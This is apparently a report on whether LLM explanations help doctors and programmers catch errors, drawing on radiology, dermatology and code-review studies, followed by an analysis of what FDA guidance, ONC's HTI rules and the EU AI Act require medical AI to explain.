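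In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, using a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a chain-of-thought explanation.

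Radiologists who received the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points (uncertainty range 0.3 to 14.2) more accurate than those who received the short answer. The short answer could also include a brief explanation, and averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the chain of thought.

The prompt that produced the longer explanations also produced better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 16 of 20 cases (80%) with the chain of thought and 15 (75%) with the short answer. If radiologists usually followed the advice, this 5-point difference could account for most of the 7.2-point advantage.

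Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of a correct diagnosis. After adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, they found that the chain of thought raised the odds of a right answer by about 65%. They also ran an analysis limited to cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all were wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the chain of thought and 89.6% with the short answer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers object that this analysis leaves out the cases where AI support mattered most. But when only the chain-of-thought advice contains the right diagnosis, nobody can tell whether the reasoning or the diagnosis helped.

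They conclude that step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their data on wrong advice don't show this advantage over the short answer. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it 30.4% of the time with the chain of thought. With the short answer, they adopted it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With the list of five diagnoses, they adopted a wrong first choice much more often, 63.3% to 80.0% of the time. Only four chain-of-thought diagnoses were wrong, though, so the particular cases could easily have affected these rates.

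The chain of thought may have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept GPT-4's correct diagnoses. They adopted these 91% to 94% of the time with the chain of thought, compared with 81% to 90% with the short answer. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so agreeing with it more often would tend to raise their scores.

### Useful explanations that may not be faithful

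The dermatology and radiology results can both be right. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and worked in their own field. In dermatology, the lay participants had no training, and the primary care physicians could seldom diagnose the photographs they were shown. The radiologists could also compare each step of GPT-4's reasoning with a case description of about 55 words. The studies also differed in their models, explanation formats and AI accuracy.

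Whether readers can check an explanation probably matters more than how long it is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a review by Fok and Weld which found that explanations help people make decisions only insofar as they make the AI's advice easier to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that automation bias increases as advice becomes harder to check.

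Neither experiment tested whether the explanations were faithful. In the dermatology study, the classifier made the diagnosis and the researchers asked GPT-4V to explain it. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's computation, so it could only justify the diagnosis. The heat maps came from the classifier's internal calculations, but people gained less from them when the AI was right.

The same model produced the radiology diagnoses and their explanations, but the explanations don't necessarily show what caused the diagnoses. In the chain-of-thought example that Spitzer and colleagues print, GPT-4 names metastatic eye cancer in its first sentence and lists its reasons afterwards, so the listed reasons could not have led it to write that diagnosis.

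Such an explanation can still be useful, because a radiologist can check the scan for the liver masses it mentions. But the radiologists' better scores don't show that GPT-4 used those masses to reach its answer, so an investigator can't use the scores to find out why it made a mistake. To test whether faithfulness itself helps, researchers could give some doctors an explanation that passes perturbation tests and others an equally convincing one that fails them, then compare how many wrong diagnoses each group catches.

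### Programmers and explanations of code

Programmers have more ways to check an answer, but they don't always use them. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people who program with AI. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every generated line before running it, and 26.7% used unit tests, which are small automated checks of separate parts of a program. Nearly all (99.1%) had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. People who read more carefully reported this less often, though a survey can't show that careful reading was the reason.

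*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help programmers judge assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Reviewing a short assertion should be easier than reviewing a whole program, but a wrong assertion can reject good code. The researchers paired each of 26 Python functions with one correct and one incorrect assertion, both generated by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They asked 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge whether the assertions were correct.

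The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement, and more experienced programmers did no better. For example, one function returned the items two lists shared, each listed once. The incorrect assertion required duplicates from the first list to be kept, so it would reject the right result for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

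Some assertions came with a comment in plain English. Comments that described the assertion exactly gave no significant improvement over no comment, although people spent longer on them. Incomplete comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, gave lower accuracy than exact ones. Accuracy was 54.3% with incomplete comments and 62.7% with none, but the researchers don't treat that difference as established. Incomplete comments raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 on a scale from 0 to 5.

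Even an exact comment may not reveal that an assertion does the wrong thing, because it describes only what the assertion does. The comment "Finds patients whose surname matches the text entered" would be true of the unsafe database query, but it leaves out how the program handles a quotation mark. Kaufman and colleagues interviewed ten more programmers and found that they often compared the assertion with the written description one condition at a time. This works well when a condition is missing, but less well when every condition seems to be there and one has a subtle error. When the programmers relied on intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

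Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, had GPT-4o review nine real changes to a public project and recommend whether to accept them. They showed 34 people with programming experience, including students, the recommendation alone, the recommendation with reasons, or both with further explanations attached to particular lines of code.

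| Advice | Average trust, out of 5 | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| With reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| With reasons and line-by-line explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% |

People trusted the fullest explanations most but agreed most often with the shorter ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that extra detail gives reviewers more to question. One participant overruled the AI after noticing that its argument seemed to contradict its recommendation. However, the difference in agreement was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A programming error also made some pairings of code and explanation more common than others, so the code itself may have affected the results.

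More importantly, the AI's recommendation always matched the project's real decision, so the accuracy score only measured how often participants agreed with the AI. The participant who spotted the contradiction was counted as wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

Explanations of how code runs may help more. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier research in which plain-language descriptions helped inexperienced programmers understand and repair generated code, especially when they clarified jargon and showed what the code did when it ran. Proposed fixes can help too. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), language models missed almost the same small share of faulty programs with and without having to write an explanation and a fix (0.8% and 1.0%), but the fixes gave developers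 something to run and test.

### Designs that make people check

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes someone stop and think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. It describes an earlier experiment in which requiring people to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. People often found the most effective designs the most frustrating.

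Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the dermatology researchers favour it. In their experiments, seeing the AI's advice first led to worse results when the advice was wrong. Seeing it first also raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points among physicians who received written explanations. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment.

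People who have already settled on an answer may reject good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when they came early, but helped little once the doctors had formed a hypothesis. If an AI is usually right, doctors who stick to their first judgement could make more wrong diagnoses than they prevent. A hospital might therefore ask for a first judgement only when a missed error would be especially dangerous. For the pneumonia patient, it could require the doctor to record any drug allergies before seeing the assistant's recommendation.

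Warnings about particular answers are less disruptive. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its advice on three of them contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

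The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights. The lights may also work less well in practice, because other models could easily detect an error that a researcher had inserted but make the same mistake as the first model when the error arises naturally. If all three models received the same record without the allergy letter, they might all give amoxicillin a green light.

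It is hard to show a model's uncertainty in a useful way. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting code by the probability of each token did not change programmers' behaviour. A low probability may mean only that several variable names were equally suitable. The same paper reports that flagging likely errors can direct programmers' attention to them. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that a health assistant should sometimes clearly warn patients not to rely heavily on its answer.

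Designers can also make checking easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more with a task when the AI's answer was easier to verify or the stakes were higher. A programming tool could try an injection attack on every new query and show the programmer any patient records that came back. A medical assistant could display "Allergy field empty; outside letters not searched" beside its recommendation, with a button that opens the letters. The message should appear only when information is missing, because doctors soon learn to ignore a warning that appears with every prescription.

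## What must medical AI explain under United States rules?

A message such as "Allergy field empty; outside letters not searched" could help the doctor treating the pneumonia patient, and in the United States it could also help keep the assistant from being regulated as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices, and a maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. To qualify, the software must, among other things, let a clinician review the basis for its recommendations.

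The Act does not create a general duty to explain. If clinicians can't review the basis for a product's recommendations, the maker can still sell it as a device, provided it meets the FDA's requirements for devices. Software that reads medical scans has reached hospitals this way for years.

### The four criteria

The FDA's guidance on the exclusion is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet all four criteria that Congress set. The last column of the table shows how a pneumonia assistant could fail each one.

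| Criterion | What it requires | How the assistant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Type of input | The software does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment | It reads the chest X-ray itself instead of the radiologist's report |
| 2. Medical information | It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | It draws on web pages that nobody has verified |
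| 3. Recommendations | It supports a health care professional's decision or makes recommendations to her | It advises the patient directly, or its output replaces the doctor's judgement |
| 4. Independent review | It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software | It names a drug without showing the patient facts and sources behind the choice |

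Small differences in design can decide whether a product is a device. A single blood pressure reading counts as medical information, but hourly readings of oxygen level and heart rate form a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device. The intended user also matters, so the same antibiotic assistant could be exempt if it is for doctors but a device if it is for patients. However, under separate policies, the FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

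The fourth criterion requires the maker to intend that clinicians review the basis for the software's recommendations and use their own judgement. Congress didn't require proof that they do so.

### What the FDA wants a clinician to see

The FDA makes four recommendations for meeting the fourth criterion. They aren't binding, and a maker can take another approach if it still enables independent review.

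The maker should state the product's purpose, intended users and intended patients. It should also list the medical information the software needs, and explain in plain language how to obtain each item, why it matters and how good the data must be.

The third recommendation covers development and validation. The maker should summarise the method behind the software's recommendations, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or AI. The maker should also describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their patients. It should report clinical study results, including any groups in which the software was untested or performed unevenly. The FDA expects adequate background on the sources even if the software is complex or proprietary.

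The last recommendation is that the software show the relevant facts about the individual patient and point out what is unknown, including missing, corrupted or unexpected data. One of the FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure, meets the criterion partly because it shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline and reports any expected information missing from the patient's record.

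Two other examples fail. One is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The maker identifies the product's purpose and users but doesn't adequately disclose which information the software uses. It also gives too little detail about the data, such as how the cases were distributed among the sites and whether the development and validation sets were independent. The clinician can't see which key variables influenced the recommendations.

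The other failed example ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It clearly identifies the information it takes from the patient's record, but it doesn't provide the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. So a long list of references would not be enough if the doctor couldn't read the studies or tell which ones applied to her patient.

### Urgent decisions

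The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, however well it explains its output, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. Software that raises an alarm when it detects possible sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can avoid FDA enforcement, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours can't.

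The FDA bases this policy partly on automation bias, which it argues grows in urgent situations, when users have too little time to consider other information. That is plausible, but doctors can miss mistakes even when they have time. In the GPT-4o trial described earlier, wrong advice misled physicians who were working on written cases and faced no emergency.

### What changed from the 2022 guidance

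The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The law firm Covington compared the January text with the 2022 version and concluded that the new guidance was not a fundamental shift.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | The software had to offer a list of options | The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria |
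| Time-critical decisions | Failed the criterion on recommendations | Fail the criterion on independent review |
| Information for clinicians | Detailed recommendations on what to disclose | Much the same, with more emphasis on usability and avoiding information overload |
| AI | No account of how an AI product could qualify | Still none |

For a product that names one drug, the most important change is the one on single recommendations. Under the 2022 guidance, its maker seemed to have to list several options even when only one made medical sense. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, said the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote into the law.

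The FDA has kept its interpretation of the law but now uses enforcement discretion, choosing not to apply the requirements to certain products. These products are still legally devices, so their legal position is less secure than that of products that meet all four criteria, because the FDA could withdraw the policy without any change in the law.

Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain how a maker should decide when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software recommends a specific antibiotic for pneumonia based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. But mild pneumonia often has more than one suitable treatment, such as amoxicillin or doxycycline. A penicillin allergy rules out amoxicillin, so whether a single recommendation is appropriate can depend on a fact the software doesn't have.

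A maker would be safer offering a short list with the reasons for and against each drug. The software should also consider allergies, which the FDA doesn't list among the inputs in its antibiotic example. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA expects recommendations to account for all material information, and it lists drug-allergy warnings as a function that can be exempt.

### Documentation for an antibiotic assistant

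Suppose a company builds an assistant on a closed language model. The assistant searches the patient's record and the hospital's guideline, then recommends an antibiotic to the doctor. The table gives invented examples of what the company could provide under each of the FDA's four recommendations.

| Subject | What the doctor could see | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "For physicians treating adults with mild pneumonia outside hospital. Do not use for suspected sepsis." | Whether the model stays within these limits when someone asks about another condition |
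| Inputs | "Uses age, symptoms, kidney function, allergy list and recent antibiotics. Check the allergy list with the patient." | What else in the prompt affects the answer, and how much |
| Development and validation | "A general language model with the hospital's 2026 guideline. Tested on 1,200 cases from four hospitals, including 90 patients with a penicillin allergy. Results for each group are attached." | What the model's provider used for training, and whether the provider has changed the model since the test |
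| This patient | "Age 72, no confusion, normal blood pressure: meets the guideline's definition of mild pneumonia. Allergy field empty; outside letters not searched." | Whether these facts led the model to choose the drug |

For the woman with the penicillin allergy, the last row is the most useful. The doctor can see from it that the assistant may have missed an allergy, and she can ask the patient. The company could produce this message with ordinary software that checks whether the field is empty and which documents the search covered, so the message would be correct whatever the language model wrote.

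The row on development would be the hardest to complete. The company can describe its own tests and the guideline, but it may not know what data the closed model was trained on or when the provider changes the model. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data represent their patients. Good results from similar hospitals might meet that need without a description of the original training data, but the FDA hasn't said whether they would.

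### A reviewable basis is not a causal explanation

Everything in the "What the doctor could see" column could be true even if the model chose amoxicillin for an unrelated reason, such as a colleague's note in the prompt. The doctor could still judge whether the guideline and the patient's details justify the drug. The FDA's recommendations are meant to support that judgement, and they don't include checking what caused the model's output.

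Some of the FDA's wording seems to go further. The agency faults the mammogram software for not showing the key variables that "influenced" its recommendations, and says that a clear account of how the logic was applied to the patient will help clinicians understand the basis for them. Read strictly, this wording requires a faithful explanation. A maker would then need evidence that the listed variables affected the output, perhaps from perturbation tests.

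The wording makes most sense for software that follows explicit rules. If a program recommends a drug because a patient meets three criteria in a guideline, those criteria both justify the recommendation and explain what produced it. A language model can list the same three criteria with its answer without having used them. The FDA doesn't discuss this difference. Usability testing is the only testing it suggests specifically for the fourth criterion. This can show whether clinicians understand the information, but not whether the information reflects how the software reached its answer.

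The more natural reading is therefore that the FDA wants a basis that a clinician can review. Makers can realistically meet that standard, whereas no current method reliably gives a faithful account of a language model's recommendation. But a product could meet the standard without showing an investigator why the model recommended amoxicillin.

### Can an open-ended model qualify?

There is a reasonable argument that generative AI can qualify for the exclusion. Congress defined the exclusion by the software's purpose and by what the clinician can review, regardless of the technology. The FDA lists AI among the methods a maker might describe and allows other ways to meet the review criterion. If a chatbot quotes a dated guideline, links to the full text and lists the patient's relevant details, a doctor can check the recommendation against them without understanding the model's weights.

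The argument against is that an open-ended model has no fixed task, so its maker can't list the inputs for every possible question or report validation results for every kind of patient. A doctor may ask about sepsis, which leaves no time for review, or upload a photograph of a rash, which is a medical image. The FDA can treat separate functions of one product differently, but a general chatbot uses the same model for all of them. A warning in the terms of use won't stop doctors from asking these questions.

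The FDA wants sources that clinicians can identify and read, but an open-ended model also draws on its training, so the sources it cites may not be the whole basis for its answer. The citation studies described earlier found that even exact quotations often fail to support every detail of a model's claim.

An assistant restricted to antibiotics for mild pneumonia has a much stronger case than a general medical chatbot, because its maker can define the inputs, test the relevant groups of patients and block urgent questions. However, Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how it will regulate newer generative products for decision support, such as chatbots for clinicians, so neither kind of product has a clear answer from the agency.

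### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA says the paper does not set expectations for the evidence that manufacturers must submit. The agency also left open whether the ideas would fit within its existing legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions for the public in the discussion paper.

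Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes assessing risk along two axes. The first is what the software does, from providing information to acting by itself. The second is the harm that could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. An assistant that lists common antibiotics would be low on the first axis, one that recommends amoxicillin for a particular patient would be higher, and an agent that orders the drug would be higher still. On the second axis, an error that causes a life-threatening allergic reaction would rank far above one that causes mild nausea.

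Neither axis measures how well a clinician can review the basis for an output. A product could therefore have the same risk rating with or without a good explanation, unless the explanation changed how strongly the product directed the clinician or how serious a mistake would be. Covington adds that the FDA hasn't shown how the ratings would correspond to its three existing device classes or how much evidence each rating would require.

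The FDA suggests assessing a product's competency before sale. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, this includes benchmarking outside the clinic and clinical confirmation. For the antibiotic assistant, benchmarking might use written cases with allergies, kidney disease and missing records, and clinical confirmation might test whether the results hold in medical practice. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitored the product closely afterwards.

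Many device makers will build on models they don't control. The FDA suggests that model providers could voluntarily give it information about a model in a master file, for instance through structured descriptions called model cards. A device maker could refer to that file in its own application with the provider's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports, and the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

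Such files would provide transparency to the regulator, but a doctor using the assistant would not necessarily see them. A model card describes the model in general, so it couldn't explain why the assistant gave her a particular recommendation. The FDA's summary lists the paper's main topics as risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring after sale, and does not list explanation as a separate topic.

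The FDA also asks how device makers could detect and respond to a provider's model updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. These updates matter for the fourth criterion too, because a description of how a model was validated can mislead a doctor if the provider has since changed the model. The FDA also invites comment on agents but has not proposed separate rules for them.

The paper doesn't settle which generative products are devices. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and Covington warned in August that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA followed a similar path with earlier medical AI, publishing a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and key guidance years later. In the meantime, its decisions on individual products showed companies what it would accept.

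### The disclosure rule that ends on 28 December

Another federal office has required some makers to disclose information about their tools, whether or not the tools were devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals. In January 2024, ONC (2024) published a rule known as HTI-1, which added requirements for predictive tools in that software, such as sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores.

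Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the requirements, which took effect in January 2025. Certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These included who developed and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and how its maker would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks and, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), publicly disclose how they did so.

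The source attributes describe a tool as a whole. A hospital could learn from them that a tool had little testing on patients over 70, for example, but not why it gave a 72-year-old woman a particular result.

ONC has removed both the source attributes and the risk-management requirements in its HTI-5 rule, finalised on 26 October 2026. The GAO, Congress's auditor, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026 in its report *Department of Health and Human Services*, with a few provisions following on 1 January 2027. The rule removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

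According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three main reasons for dropping the AI requirements: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so it can't be compared directly with the value of the disclosures.

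A large majority of public comments on the disclosures opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that the main readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and oversee AI tools, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a good reply to the first reason, because a hospital committee might read a disclosure once and reject an unsuitable tool, which would protect thousands of patients even if no doctor read it. Still, the government said in 2023 that it wanted clinical users to be able to assess the algorithms they relied on, so clinicians' lack of interest does show that the rule missed part of its purpose.

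ONC's third reason leaves a gap, because the FDA doesn't review decision support that meets the four criteria. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum for many such tools. That is slightly overstated, since a tool must still enable independent review to stay exempt from device regulation. The FDA's recommendations also overlap with the source attributes on intended use, data and validation, but they aren't binding and don't cover who funded a tool or how its maker will monitor it.

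Nonalgorithmic illustrates the value of outside checks with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%, so clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The companies running the AI earn part of their pay from savings on denied requests, a conflict of interest that a disclosure about funding might reveal. The approval figures came from records of the AI in use, so they are better evidence for keeping such records than for the source attributes.

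After 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes can require them in its contract with the developer. Smaller hospitals may find this difficult. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reports that small and rural providers cited their weak bargaining position in opposing a separate proposal to remove the privacy and security criteria from certification. ONC kept those criteria. The same hospitals would have no more power to demand a description of an AI tool's training data, and they are less likely to have staff who could test the tool.

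## What must medical AI explain under European and British rules?

In the European Union (EU), software is a medical device if its maker intends it to guide the diagnosis or treatment of individual patients. Letting doctors review the basis for each recommendation doesn't exempt it, though this can exempt some software in the United States. The EU's AI Act adds duties for many of these devices, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the main ones until August 2028. For now, a patient who asks why an assistant recommended amoxicillin has to rely mostly on older laws, such as data protection law, which gives patients some rights to information.

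### When medical software counts as high-risk

The 2024 AI Act puts most of its duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. Providers develop a system and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers use it in their work. For the pneumonia assistant, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Most high-risk medical software falls under Article 6(1) of the Act. This article covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, if those laws require an outside assessment before sale. One of these laws, the Medical Devices Regulation, sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. Manufacturers of devices in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent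 organisation approved by a national authority. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), a body of national regulators, confirms that AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk.

The pneumonia assistant is therefore high-risk. A wrong recommendation could kill a patient with a severe allergy, which is a reason to put it in class III, but the AI Act's duties would be the same in class IIa.

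Some software with the same dangers falls outside the high-risk rules. According to MDCG, a device that a hospital makes for its own use under the in-house exemption is not high-risk under Article 6(1), and neither is most class I software. A general chatbot isn't a medical device if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use, even if doctors ask it about antibiotics every day. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), published in May, give practical examples for borderline products. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the draft adds no new obligations.

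Some health software also falls under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. These include emergency patient triage and decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare services. Triage software that is also a medical device is high-risk under both provisions.

### Logs, instructions and oversight

*Article 12*, *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86* of the Act matter most for explanation. The European Commission publishes their current text.

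Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale and monitor its operation in use. The article lists the minimum contents of a log for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, but not for medical systems, so it doesn't expressly require a record of the prompt or the retrieved passages. Even so, a manufacturer would have a weak case for logging only times, errors and version numbers in the pneumonia assistant, because such a log could not reveal that the search had missed the allergy letter, which is the kind of risk the article is meant to expose. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

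*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a full record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible for what. For example, the doctor who approved amoxicillin may have thought the assistant had searched outside letters, while the manufacturer expected her to ask about allergies. The argument is a good reason to record what the doctor saw and opened, but it is less convincing as a reading of the law, since Article 12 requires traceability of the system's functioning and doesn't mention the user's understanding.

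Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The manufacturer's instructions must cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks, and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

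The wording suggests that manufacturers need only describe any explanation features a high-risk system has, although it could also mean that every such system needs some way of explaining its output. A doctor can interpret "amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day" and compare it with a guideline without knowing what caused the model to write it. The instructions must also be correct, so a manufacturer that describes a model's written reasoning as the cause of its recommendations would need evidence. The hint tests described earlier suggest that the claim would often be false.

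Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is probably weak protection, since wrong advice seems to have misled even physicians with AI training in the GPT-4o trial described earlier. The article does not expressly require a manufacturer to show that doctors catch the system's mistakes, although a trial with planted errors would be the most direct evidence of effective oversight.

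### Who can demand an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main elements of a decision about her and the AI system's role in it. This right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

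Annex III doesn't list medical devices as a category, so the woman with pneumonia can't use Article 86 to ask about the antibiotic assistant, even though it is high-risk. She could use Article 86 if triage software in the emergency department gave her a low priority and staff relied on that rating. Among medical systems, the article covers only the few in Annex III. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) is therefore too broad when it says that the Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations.

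Article 26 contains a related duty, which the law firm Taylor Wessing describes as a duty to tell people when a deployer uses high-risk AI in decisions about them. This duty also covers only Annex III systems, so a hospital has no duty under Article 26 to tell the pneumonia patient that her doctor used an AI assistant.

Even for triage software, the hospital has to explain its own decision, which is easier than explaining the model's output. It could say that the software suggested low priority after a nurse entered a cough and a mild fever, and that the nurse agreed. That describes the software's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't show whether the cough and fever caused the model's suggestion, and the article doesn't clearly require the hospital to find out.

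### What applies now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The table combines its provisions with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Medical Devices Regulation and data protection law | In force |
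| AI Act duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025; enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| Training staff to understand AI (Article 4) | In force since 2 February 2025, but now only a duty to support staff's learning, not to ensure a sufficient level |
| Articles 12 to 14 for Annex III systems, such as emergency triage | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
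| Articles 12 to 14 for medical devices under Article 6(1) | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Not expressly postponed, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 wasn't postponed, so it seems to apply from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The Commission's timeline doesn't list Article 86 among the rules that authorities now enforce. A patient could argue that the right already exists because Annex III itself lists emergency triage, but a hospital would have the stronger argument because the classification provisions don't apply yet.

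The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A manufacturer that first sells the pneumonia assistant in June 2028 can keep selling the same version to private hospitals without meeting Articles 12 to 14, but if it waits until September 2028, it must comply from the start. Older systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant design change.

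A product built on a closed model may lose this exemption without its manufacturer intending it. The law doesn't specify whether replacing one language model with another is a significant change in design, but it probably is if the recommendations change noticeably. The manufacturer may not know about a change if the provider updates the model under the same name.

The European Union also considered a larger change for medical devices. In March 2026 the European Parliament supported moving them and other products to Section B of Annex I, according to *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* by the Portuguese innovation institute IPN. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to products in that section. The final law moved only machinery, so medical devices remain under the full high-risk rules. According to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the July law, the Commission's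 health department had separately proposed taking AI medical devices out of those rules unless the Commission later brought them back.

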